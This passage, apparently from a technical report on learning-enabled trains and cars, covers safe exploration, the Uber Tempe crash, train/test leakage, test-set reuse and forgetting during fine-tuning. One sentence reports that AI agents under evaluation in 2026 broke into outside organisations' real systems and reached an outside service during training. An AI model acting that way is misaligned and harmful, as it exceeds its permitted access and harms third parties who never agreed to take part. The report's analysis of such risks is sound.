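Zhao's study tried to remove both weaknesses in a simulation of Chengdu's metro line 17, with eight sections in each direction and a train of about 338 tonnes. The learner received the train's position, speed and running time, and could set any command from full braking to full traction. Its reward fell with energy use, deviation from the timetable and abrupt changes in acceleration.

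When the shield rejected a command, a search procedure simulated the next few steps for each safe alternative and chose the one with the best expected return. A second network learned from the best complete runs, including the substituted commands, so that the shield would intervene less often. Zhao built the method on two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and SAC, and compared it with each algorithm alone and with an ordinary shield added.

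The simulated trains never exceeded the speed limit on any of the 16 sections, although the results table counts overspeeds only for the new method. After training, the SAC version triggered its shield less than once per run on average on every section, compared with 18 to 104 times for the same algorithm with an ordinary shield. The improvement was less consistent with DDPG, and on one section interventions fell only from 18.8 to 18.6 per run.

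However, the trains were often late. Of the 32 average running times, 30 were longer than planned, five of them by more than the 30 seconds the study allowed. On one section planned to take 86 seconds, the SAC version averaged 136. The reported energy savings are hard to interpret because slower trains generally use less energy and because the simulated figures, unlike the planned ones, include energy recovered in braking.

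A further test ran controllers trained on one section on other sections. On one of these other sections, the shield never intervened, but the SAC controller took 391 seconds instead of the planned 204. The run would have looked like a success if judged only by the number of interventions.

The study was done entirely in simulation. This is enough to show that a policy can learn to rely less on its shield, but not that the shield would work on a real line, where the braking rate might differ from the one in the shield's model.

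### Handing over to a simpler controller

A takeover controller leaves the learning system in charge until danger approaches, then replaces it completely. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes one for a six-rotor drone. Engineers define a safety envelope, the set of states in which the drone may operate. A complex, unverified autopilot flies the mission. If the drone is about to leave the envelope, a switch hands control to a simple recovery controller, which cuts the thrust and opens a parachute.

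The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Lazarus and colleagues trained the switch in simulation, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the envelope and a smaller penalty, α, for opening the parachute. Opening the parachute gives the lower expected penalty roughly when the chance of leaving the envelope exceeds α. If α is 0.1, the switch leaves the parachute closed until that chance reaches about 10%, so choosing α is a safety decision.

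Even this learner needed careful exploration, because opening a parachute cannot be undone in flight. If random exploration had a 1 in 200 chance of opening it at each step, about 92% of 500-step flights would end with the parachute opening, and the learner would have few completed missions to learn from. The team kept the switching rule simple enough for people to inspect, and in their experiments it outperformed a hand-designed one.

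The method assumes that a recovery controller exists and works from every state in which it might take over. For a train, the obvious choice is the emergency brake. But a train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 247 metres to stop, so if its sensors first detect a person 200 metres ahead, it cannot stop in time. For a car, stopping in a fast lane can itself cause a crash. Switching to the recovery controller very early avoids some of these failures, but the learning system then spends little time in control and collects little data.

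### Learning at reduced power

Another approach accepts that the learner will make mistakes and limits the damage those mistakes can do. Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues, in *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology*, tested it on a real cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The learner adjusted 14 settings to keep the proton beam on its intended path and reduce losses from it.

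Operators set up the machine at a beam current of about 2 milliamperes, but the learner trained at about 20 microamperes, a hundredth of that. At the machine's final energy of 72 million electronvolts, the lower current cut the beam's power from about 144 kilowatts to 1.4 kilowatts. The smaller beam also left more room for adjustments. The team had mapped which values of the two most powerful settings were safe, and had trained some models beforehand on archived data.

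Automatic checks ran alongside the accelerator's own protection. If the beam current, losses or phase signals went out of range, the software returned to a slight variation of the best settings so far. A second alarm within 15 seconds suspended learning until the beam current had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

Over a 12-day campaign, the learner tuned five configurations of the machine, taking between 52 minutes and almost six hours for each. It set off 88 alarms. Haj Tahar and colleagues describe these as confined to early exploration, but their table shows that seven occurred after the learner had reached the team's standard for convergence. The fastest configuration set off none, perhaps because the team had given the learner a narrower range of settings for it.

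The result is more persuasive than a simulation because the learner controlled real equipment. It is weaker evidence about operation at full power, because the paper gives no separate results for the full day scheduled at higher current, and protons repel one another more strongly in a denser beam.

A railway could apply the principle by starting at low speed, because a train at 20 km/h has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 80 km/h. But an obstacle detector that has time to scan an object twice at 20 km/h may not have time at 80 km/h, so the safer, low-speed trials don't test the harder task of detecting obstacles at the higher speed.

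### What careful exploration leaves out

The better these protections work, the less often the system encounters the states they guard against. A train whose shield keeps it below 119 km/h produces no data on its behavior at 125 km/h. If a safety driver always brakes three seconds before a possible collision, the recordings don't show what the car would have done in those three seconds. The developer then has a clean safety record but hardly any examples of the events that matter most.

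Amodei and colleagues suggest that a system learn about danger in a simulator and then explore more cautiously in the real world, though they expect some real exploration will always be necessary because simulators leave things out. The accelerator campaign shows why the simulator needs to match the real system. Pretraining on a model built from archived data helped the learner settle faster in one configuration. In another, where that model did not fit the machine well, the pretrained learner did worse than one that started from scratch.

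Engineers can also stage hazards on a closed track, with a dummy pedestrian or an object on the rails. This produces real sensor data without endangering a pedestrian, and engineers can repeat a scene at several speeds. Waymo, for example, has tested lost traction on a closed course. However, engineers can only stage hazards they have thought of. If a detector trains on the same dummy 500 times, it may learn to recognize that dummy's jacket rather than pedestrians in general, so the final test should include figures and scenes it has never encountered.

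Demonstrations from skilled drivers also reduce the need for exploration. They give the learner a reasonable starting policy, and the developer can limit how far the learner departs from that policy. Ordinary trips rarely show a recovery from trouble, but an instructor on a test track can record one by deliberately letting the car skid and then regaining control. Doing this on a public road would be reckless.

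None of these sources replaces field experience, but together they can reduce how much the system has to learn around people. Before field learning begins, the developer still has to argue that the remaining learning is safe enough, and that argument usually relies heavily on the safety driver.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system had been in control for about 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data.

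| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
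| 1.5 | It returned to "unknown object", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It predicted a bicycle directly in its path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software did not work out where she was going. It discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the car covered about 19 metres. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the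 impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but it indicates how much protection Uber had removed.

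That left the operator, who was alone in the car. Uber had reduced the crew from two to one less than five months earlier, according to Fortune (2019). Her phone was streaming a television programme, and for about a third of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. A camera had been filming her, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

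The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

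Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the system in control. The repetition may have made it harder for her to stay alert. Even after all those trips, the system was not designed to handle someone walking across the road. The company's earlier incidents had given little warning of this, since in 33 of 37 cases another vehicle had struck the test car.

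After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems active. It also changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. The second operator and Volvo's emergency braking needed no further learning, and both had been available before the crash.

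### People who have not agreed to take part

Uber's operator had chosen the job and completed three weeks of training, but Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, treat this kind of road testing as exploration, because companies put pedestrians and other drivers at risk to collect data for developing their systems. They argue that justifying this risk is an ethical dilemma. Employees and early riders can read the terms and decline, but a pedestrian usually cannot tell which software version an approaching car is running or refuse to share the road with it.

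The usual defence of testing automated cars on public streets is that everyone who uses a street accepts some danger from other people's driving, including learners', and that better automated cars could eventually save lives. This is reasonable if the test car and its safety driver together pose no more danger to bystanders than an ordinary car. In Tempe, though, Uber had no good grounds for assuming that its safety driver was an effective safeguard. If testing adds risk, future benefits are a weaker defence, because the people who bear the risk may not be those who benefit.

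Language-model agents raised a similar problem in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into outside organisations' real systems, and OpenAI also reported that an agent had reached an outside service during training. The people who depended on those systems, like pedestrians near a test car, had not agreed to take part.

A robotaxi company cannot ask every pedestrian for permission, so it needs other ways to respect their interests. It can tell residents where and when it is testing, publish its incidents and insure people against harm. It can also keep untested behaviour away from schools and busy crossings until it has evidence from quieter places. Testing permits let a public authority set conditions on pedestrians' behalf. This is easier for railways, because the people near a closed line at night are mostly workers who know a test is under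 way.

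## Exploitation: when the test environment has supplied the training data

By the end of trial running, the model has trained on every curve, signal and platform edge on the line. It has also trained on local objects that general datasets lack, such as the operator's maintenance trolleys or a life-size advertising figure on a platform. Engineers can also count how often each situation occurs and put more effort into the common ones, although small counts are unreliable. If they recorded ten encounters with track workers in fog over six months, the long-run average for a six-month period could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 18.

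Training on data from the test environment makes the test less independent. Trains pass the same places every day, so even a held-out recording of a familiar platform is only partly new to the detector. The detector could score well on it either because it recognises people on any platform or because it has learned what this platform looks like when empty.

### How far a model can drive from memory

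Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, measured how well a driving model can perform from knowledge of a place alone. They disconnected the cameras from DrivoR, a model that plans a car's path for the next four seconds, and gave it stored summaries of up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres, along with the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation command. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded city driving that awards up to 100 points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress.

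The original model scored 93.7. The version without cameras could not see the traffic but still scored 91.1, partly by driving cautiously where traffic was usually dense. Without cameras or memories, the score was 72.9.

Memory was much less useful in a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next. In 21 safety tests with extra road users inserted into the scenes, the camera version scored 53.8 and the memory version 28.1. The sample is small, but the result matters for an obstacle detector, whose main job is to find things that were not there on earlier runs.

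### Leakage on a railway

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of the field, defines data leakage as giving a model information during training that it would not normally have in service, which usually inflates its test score. On a metro, the position of the platforms is legitimate knowledge because the train will pass them every day, but the appearance of a particular worker on a particular night is not.

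Suppose a train approaches a track worker for 20 seconds and records 93 frames at Deutsche Bahn's frame rate. Software then randomly assigns each frame to the training set (80% chance) or the test set (20% chance). About 19 frames end up in the test set, and each has a 96% chance of having at least one adjacent frame in the training set.

Keeping each run whole removes that problem but leaves others. If the invented railway is 20 km long, its fleet passes each point 200 times a day. Several trains will record the same worker in the same jacket and drizzle, and some of those runs may go to training and others to testing. The poles and platforms behind the worker appear in every run.

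Even a little leakage can raise test scores. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) reports an experiment on car camera data in which researchers added leaked images to a clean split in steps, and detection scores rose by more than 12% at each of the first two. On a split that already leaked, adding more leaked images never raised the scores by more than 5%. The paper uses this difference to check for leakage. Engineers leak some test data on purpose, and if the score hardly changes, the split was probably contaminated already.

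Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, separated the effect of knowing a place from that of having trained on a particular scene. In NAVSIM's standard split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They redrew the split by district, which cut that share to 0.2%, and trained a second version of each model on the new split. They then compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, though the first version had often trained on other drives through the same places.

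The three models with cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when they had not trained in those places. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a street, lost 1.5 points. For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where one of the first version's training drives had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. On scenes the first version had trained on, the gap was about 7 points, so nearly all of its advantage seems to have come from knowing the place. Much of the loss came from complete failures. DiffusionDrive scored zero on 5.4% of scenes when it had trained in those places and 10.6% when it had not.

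Löwens and his co-authors had reached a different conclusion three months earlier. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model there, and its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7 on a harder version of the benchmark. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in other cities. Poh's team points out that the harder benchmark includes artificial views from positions the original car never occupied, where having memorised a place may help less. That is plausible, but the difference in models could also explain the conflicting results. For a railway, the test on recorded scenes is the closer comparison, because a train's view of a place is always from almost exactly the same position.

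### Frames, runs, seasons and stretches of line

A developer can reduce leakage by keeping larger units together when dividing the data into training and test sets. Each choice of unit still leaves the two sets with something in common, which changes what the test score measures.

| Unit kept together | What both sets still share | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Run, day, place and often the same person | Performance on images almost identical to the training images |
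| Run | Places, and often the day's weather and workers | Performance on another run in similar conditions |
| Season | Places and equipment | Performance on the same line in weather and light that are new to the model |
| Stretch of line | Days, weather and equipment | Performance at places that are new to the model |

A metro train that will never leave its line needs to work there on future days, so splitting the data by date best matches its real task. A robotaxi company that extends its service area every few months needs a split by place. Developers can also combine the two. On the invented railway, they could train on days 1 to 120 with a 3 km stretch left out, then test on days 130 to 150 on both the familiar track and the omitted stretch. The ten-day gap keeps most short-lived worksites from appearing in both the training and test data. The difference between the two scores would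 show how much the detector depends on having seen the track before.

In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) used splits of this kind to test models that map the surrounding road from sensor data. The data came from two public datasets, nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (six American cities). The table gives the mean average precision of one camera-based model, MapTRv2.

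| Dataset | Original split | New streets in the same cities | Other cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Most of the drop in score on nuScenes occurs in the second column, where the model is still tested in the cities it was trained in. Over 80% of the original test samples were within five metres of a training sample, and the dataset covers only about 5 km², so the model could score well by reproducing a memorised map. Argoverse 2 covers 17 km² and has less overlap. Detecting people depends less on street layout than drawing a map does, so an obstacle detector's score might drop less.

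Railway researchers have begun to adopt the same practice. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) splits its 2,500 images for object and track detection by location, with 1,500 for training and 500 each for validation and testing.

### Counting encounters instead of frames

Frames recorded during one approach to one worker provide largely the same evidence. Bätz and colleagues note that FRSign, a French dataset of railway signals, has 105,352 images, but its effective size is much smaller because successive frames are so similar.

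Statisticians have a standard correction for repeated measurements. If a test contains N frames in groups of m, the effective sample is roughly

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames from the same group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 encounters with people, each lasting 50 frames. If ρ is 0.9, because the detector usually either finds someone throughout or misses them throughout, the 50,000 frames are worth about 1,110 independent ones. If 200 of the encounters involve the same crew on the same night, even that figure is too high.

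Extra frames from the same drives also do little to improve performance on new streets. Lilja and colleagues trained their nuScenes model on four times as many frames from the same drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 on new streets. The additional frames mainly helped the model reproduce places it had been trained on.

Resampling whole drives is an alternative to the correction formula. Poh's team drew drives at random from its test data, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap between the two versions. It did this 2,000 times. In the middle 95% of the results, DiffusionDrive's overall loss was between 4.7 and 7.6 points. Resampling individual frames would treat near-copies as separate evidence and make the range too narrow.

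### Testing many versions on one hold-out set

A clean split can still lose its value through repeated use. Suppose the hold-out set has n independent scenes and the detector is either right or wrong on each. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by ε or more to 2·exp(−2nε²). If the developer accepts a probability δ of being misled, the margin is

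ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 scenes and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the developer tests k versions and wants the same confidence that all the results lie within the margin, the permitted error probability for each version falls to δ/k. The formula becomes √(ln(2k/δ)/2n), which gives about 2.0 points for 100 versions. The increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the developer fixed all 100 versions before seeing any score.

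Developers usually test a version, change something because of the result, and test again. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, explain that the worst-case error then grows in proportion to √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n). With k = 100 versions and n = 10,000 scenes, √(k/n) is 0.1, so the error can be of the order of 10 percentage points.

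Random guessing can show where this error comes from. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random guesses about whether each scene contains a person. Each set scores close to 50%, but by luck some score 50.4% and others 49.6%. They reverse the guesses in every set that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote across all 100 sets for each scene. The vote scores about 53% on this hold-out set and 50% on any new one, because the scores contain a little information about the correct labels. The gain is 3 points rather than 10 because √(k/n) gives only the order of magnitude, and more sophisticated procedures produce larger gains.

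In practice, the damage has usually been much smaller. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had used for years. Models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, with no sign of diminishing returns. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports a similar finding from about a hundred machine-learning competitions. One likely reason is that models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so testing 100 versions reveals less about the test set than testing 100 unrelated guesses would.

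In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. In each experiment, they drew 30 combinations of training settings and chose the best one, once with a validation set and once with the test set. Choosing with the test set inflated the score, but in 20 of the 24 comparisons in their main results, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On one image collection, the two methods gave the same score in almost half the runs, nearly always because both led to the same settings.

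This is only partly reassuring for a railway. Fregonara's team drew the 30 combinations at random before looking at any score, which resembles the milder case in which all versions are fixed in advance. An engineer who looks at the missed workers in a hold-out set and then collects more pictures of similar workers uses much more information than a score. Feldman and colleagues also show that a test set with many possible labels is harder to overfit. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, gained only about 3% after 5,000 tests. A system that chooses only between "person" and "clear" does not have this protection.

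n also has to count independent scenes. With 1,000 independent encounters instead of 10,000, the margins of 1.4 and 2.0 points become 4.3 and 6.4. None of these margins is nearly small enough for dangerous misses, which should be so rare that evidence about them has to come from distance driven as well.

### Keeping the test independent

The most direct protection is to keep the hold-out set away from the developer. An independent assessor can choose the dates and the stretch of line, store the recordings and run each frozen version on them. RAIL-BENCH similarly withholds the correct labels for its test images and automatically scores the predictions users upload. Someone could still upload many versions and learn from the scores, so an assessor should also limit and log the number of tests.

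The assessor can keep the margin smaller by revealing less after each test. Suppose the assessor reports only "pass" or "fail" for each of the invented railway's six versions. The first version does not depend on any test result. The second can take one of two forms, depending on the first answer, the third one of four, and so on. There are therefore at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 possible versions. The formula for versions fixed in advance applies with k = 63, and the margin on 10,000 scenes is about 2.0 points, even though the developer reacted to every answer. If the assessor instead reports the exact number of correct scenes, each result has 10,001 possible values, and the same reasoning guarantees only a margin of about 5.0 points. The argument assumes that the developer learns nothing else about the test set.

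Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generalize this argument and give a method that protects a reused test set while still returning useful scores. The basic idea is to add a little random noise, which makes it harder to exploit the accidents of one sample. According to Feldman and colleagues, noise can reduce the worst-case error from about √(k/n) to roughly k^¼/√n. In the example with 100 versions, that is a drop from 10 points to about 3. They also describe the Ladder, a method that reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

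Testing every version on fresh data gives the cleanest result but uses the most scenes. By the formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), six versions with a margin of 2 points and 95% confidence overall need about 6,850 new scenes each, or 41,000 in total. If these have to be independent encounters with people, one line may not supply enough in six months. A sensible compromise is to let engineers inspect part of the test data after each release, move that part into the training set and replace it with new recordings. The assessor would keep a second set sealed until the last version before the line opens.

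### Moving to another city or line

Evidence from one site transfers poorly to another, although the size of the drop varies widely. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a driving model only on Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The average error in its planned paths rose from 0.61 metres to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres. The collision rate of those paths rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%, but the Boston figure is too small for the ratio to mean much. If the Boston test included streets the model had trained on, as the standard nuScenes split does, some of the difference comes from the model's memory of those streets.

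Models that learn by trial and error in a single simulated town can do much worse. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained several such models in one town and tested them in four others, including one with large highways and one with roads on several levels. Three of the methods had average success rates between 5.8% and 14.3% in the new towns.

Railway comparisons are rarer and harder to interpret. The detector that Neumaier and colleagues fine-tuned on Hamburg recordings became worse at finding people in other railway scenes. In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, Josh H, John McD and colleagues (2025) trained a different detector on the same Hamburg dataset and tested it on British signals at 400 metres. They chose that distance because British drivers should be able to see a signal four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 metres. The detector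 found none of the signals. The change of country is only one possible cause, since a signal at that distance covers just a few pixels and the dataset concentrates on obstacles and track.

Adapting to the new site recovers some of the loss. When the Boston model adjusted itself to its new inputs, it recovered between 10% and 36% of the lost path accuracy in each of the three Singapore districts. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving models from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh without recordings of local drivers, and the adapted models did substantially better than the originals. These results are the best argument for learning on site and show why a developer shouldn't rely on test scores from the previous city.

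### What six months leave out

If the invented railway runs its trials from April to September, the recordings contain no snow, no fallen leaves on the rails and no low winter sun shining into the camera. The developer can split the data by season to compare spring with late summer, but has no winter data to hold out. A trial that starts in October may also record no snow, as Waymo found in Denver's snowless winter.

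Irregular events are also likely to be missing. An event that happens at random, once a year on average, has about a 61% chance of not happening in any given six months. Even a full year would include only one autumn, so all the autumn recordings would come from that year's weather.

A written ODD makes some of these gaps visible. Fraunhofer's ODD Workbench software compares the stated operating conditions with the available test data and shows where they do not match. If the ODD includes snow and the test set has none, the developer can record data on a line that already has snow, delay approval for winter running, or open with a rule that stops driverless trains when snow falls. The software can find gaps only for conditions that someone has thought to write down. For conditions nobody listed, Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes a method, PROWL, that detects objects outside the ODD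 without labelled examples of them, but it gives no accuracy figures.

### Models made for a single route

Some railway researchers think trying to build a general model is a mistake. Josh H and colleagues argue that railway autonomy must be specific to the route, just as human drivers have to learn a route before they may drive trains on it. Apart from weather, lighting and occasional obstacles, a route's surroundings stay the same, so engineers can analyse the hazards of one line instead of all possible lines. The team divides a journey into states such as cruising or braking, with landmarks marking the change from one to the next. A railway professional then decides which measurements matter most in each state.

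The researchers tested the idea on 25 simulated runs between Swalwell Junction and Newcastle in northern England. A model that predicted the next power or brake setting was about 5% more accurate in most states when it used these weights. The result modestly supports the theory. The runs produced more than 2 million data points but covered only one route. The professional also adjusted the weights for the best results, and the researchers had trouble reproducing part of the method outside the simulator. They acknowledge that applying the approach to other routes will need further work.

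The main objection is that routes change. Poh's team found a scene in which models trained on the location left out a piece of drivable road visible to the cameras, because it was also missing from the map labels used in training. A detector overfitted to a platform could make a similar mistake after builders move a fence or open a new crossing. It might also treat a person as part of the background if a post had stood in the same spot during training.

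One way to reduce this dependence is to learn features that all railways share. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) trained a network to recognise the pattern of rails and sleepers in small patches of an image, and to treat anything on the track that does not fit the pattern as a possible obstacle. The network needs no list of obstacles and no pictures of the particular line, but it checks only the track, so it would miss, for example, a child running towards the track from the platform.

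Route knowledge is more useful on a railway than on a street because tracks change slowly and the operator usually knows about changes in advance. An operator could reasonably begin service with a detector fine-tuned on its own line, provided that the developer has also tested it on a stretch excluded from training. If the detector finds 99% of test figures on familiar track and 93% on the excluded stretch, the operator should expect a rate closer to 93% around a newly rebuilt station until the developer has recorded the new layout and trained the detector on it.

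## What fine-tuning can damage

The detector that Neumaier and colleagues fine-tuned on recordings from Hamburg became worse at finding people. A neural network uses the same weights for many abilities, so training that improves one can weaken another. Fine-tuning can also make the software around the model work less well, because engineers tuned that software to the old version's output.

### How new training overwrites old abilities

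Catastrophic forgetting is a severe loss of earlier abilities during later training. Suppose L_new is the loss on the site recordings and L_old is the loss on the data from earlier training. Each small fine-tuning step reduces L_new and changes L_old by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

Each step that improves performance on the new scenes also lowers the old loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing directions. Nothing in L_new counteracts that rise, because L_new contains no old scenes.

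Suppose one weight strengthens the detector's response both to shiny wet rails and to the reflective vests of track workers. On a line where wet rails cause many false alarms, fine-tuning lowers the weight. The false alarms stop, but the detector also responds less strongly to workers. If the fine-tuning recordings contain few workers, little pushes the weight back up.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π₀.₅, a robot model from Physical Intelligence with about 2.7 billion parameters, on five tasks one after another, using 500 demonstrations for each. The table gives scores out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished attempts.

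| Task, in order of training | Trained on this task alone | After all five tasks | After all five, with old examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press a button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold a towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push a box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

The team used one random seed, so small differences mean little, but the fall from 97.5 to 0 is far too large to be noise.

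A railway detector should forget less than this, because it still has to find people and trains after fine-tuning and only the surroundings change. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less forgetting when the classes stay the same than when new ones are added. In *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined Faster R-CNN, the design Neumaier's team used, and found that forgetting occurs mainly in the part that classifies each region, while the part that positions the boxes forgets little. After fine-tuning, a detector might therefore still locate a person but label them as something else.

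A better average can hide such a loss, as it did in some driving models. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, used 1,000 pictures with rare content, such as animals or debris, to test models that describe road scenes in words. Models that developers had fine-tuned for driving kept only about 30% to 74% of their original recall of noteworthy objects. The best of them, RecogDrive-8B, improved from 42.4 to 45.5 on questions about traffic, but its recall of noteworthy objects fell from 55.2 to 41.3.

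Another language model assigned these scores by grading written answers, and the tests involved no driving. Mao and colleagues attribute much of the forgetting to overfitting to the wording of the training questions. Some of the models may therefore still detect a rock as well as before but mention it less reliably in their answers.

### Replay, penalties and adapters

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the last column of the robot table, Zhu and colleagues drew about a fifth of the training batches from stored demonstrations. Storing only 2% of all demonstrations was enough to keep scores on earlier tasks from falling on average, while with 0.2% they fell by about nine points. How often the model trained on stored demonstrations mattered more than how many were stored. When only 5% of batches came from storage, scores on earlier tasks fell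 by 21 points. When half did, the model retained old skills best but learned new ones less well.

Replay lengthened training on each new task from 4,000 steps to 5,000. Access to the old data may be a bigger problem. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that a customer who fine-tunes a robot model with replay must collect, store and train on the original kind of data. A railway that buys a detector may not have the manufacturer's recordings. Generated images are a risky substitute. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a road-scene model that replayed them forgot more than one trained without replay, because errors in the images and their labels carried over into training.

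A second remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published a well-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. It minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²,

where θ₀,ᵢ is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old outputs depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.1, a weight with F = 100 adds 0.5 to the loss and one with F = 1 adds 0.005. The developer no longer needs the old data once the F values exist, but has to store them and the old weights during training. A high λ also slows new learning. And because Fᵢ is an average over the old data, a weight that matters only for a rare hazard may get little protection.

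Developers can also freeze the old weights and train a small set of new ones. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices that together form an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly.

While the adapter is in place, however, it can change the output for any input. When Mao and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model, it kept 64.6% of its recall of noteworthy objects with LoRA and 64.3% with full fine-tuning. Its traffic-question score fell from 28.7 to 22.3 with LoRA but rose to 35.4 with full fine-tuning. With several adapters and a component that chooses between them by scene, the model kept 79% of its recall and scored 41.0. The model in the road-scene study lost nothing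 when it kept a separate expert for each condition, but its selector only had to tell ideal conditions from adverse ones, and it was always right. On a railway, the selector would be another component that could fail, perhaps at dusk or in light fog.

### Cases that the new version gets wrong

To find this kind of damage, a developer has to compare the two versions case by case. Researchers also call a regression a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate over N test cases as

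NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old version right and new version wrong],

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

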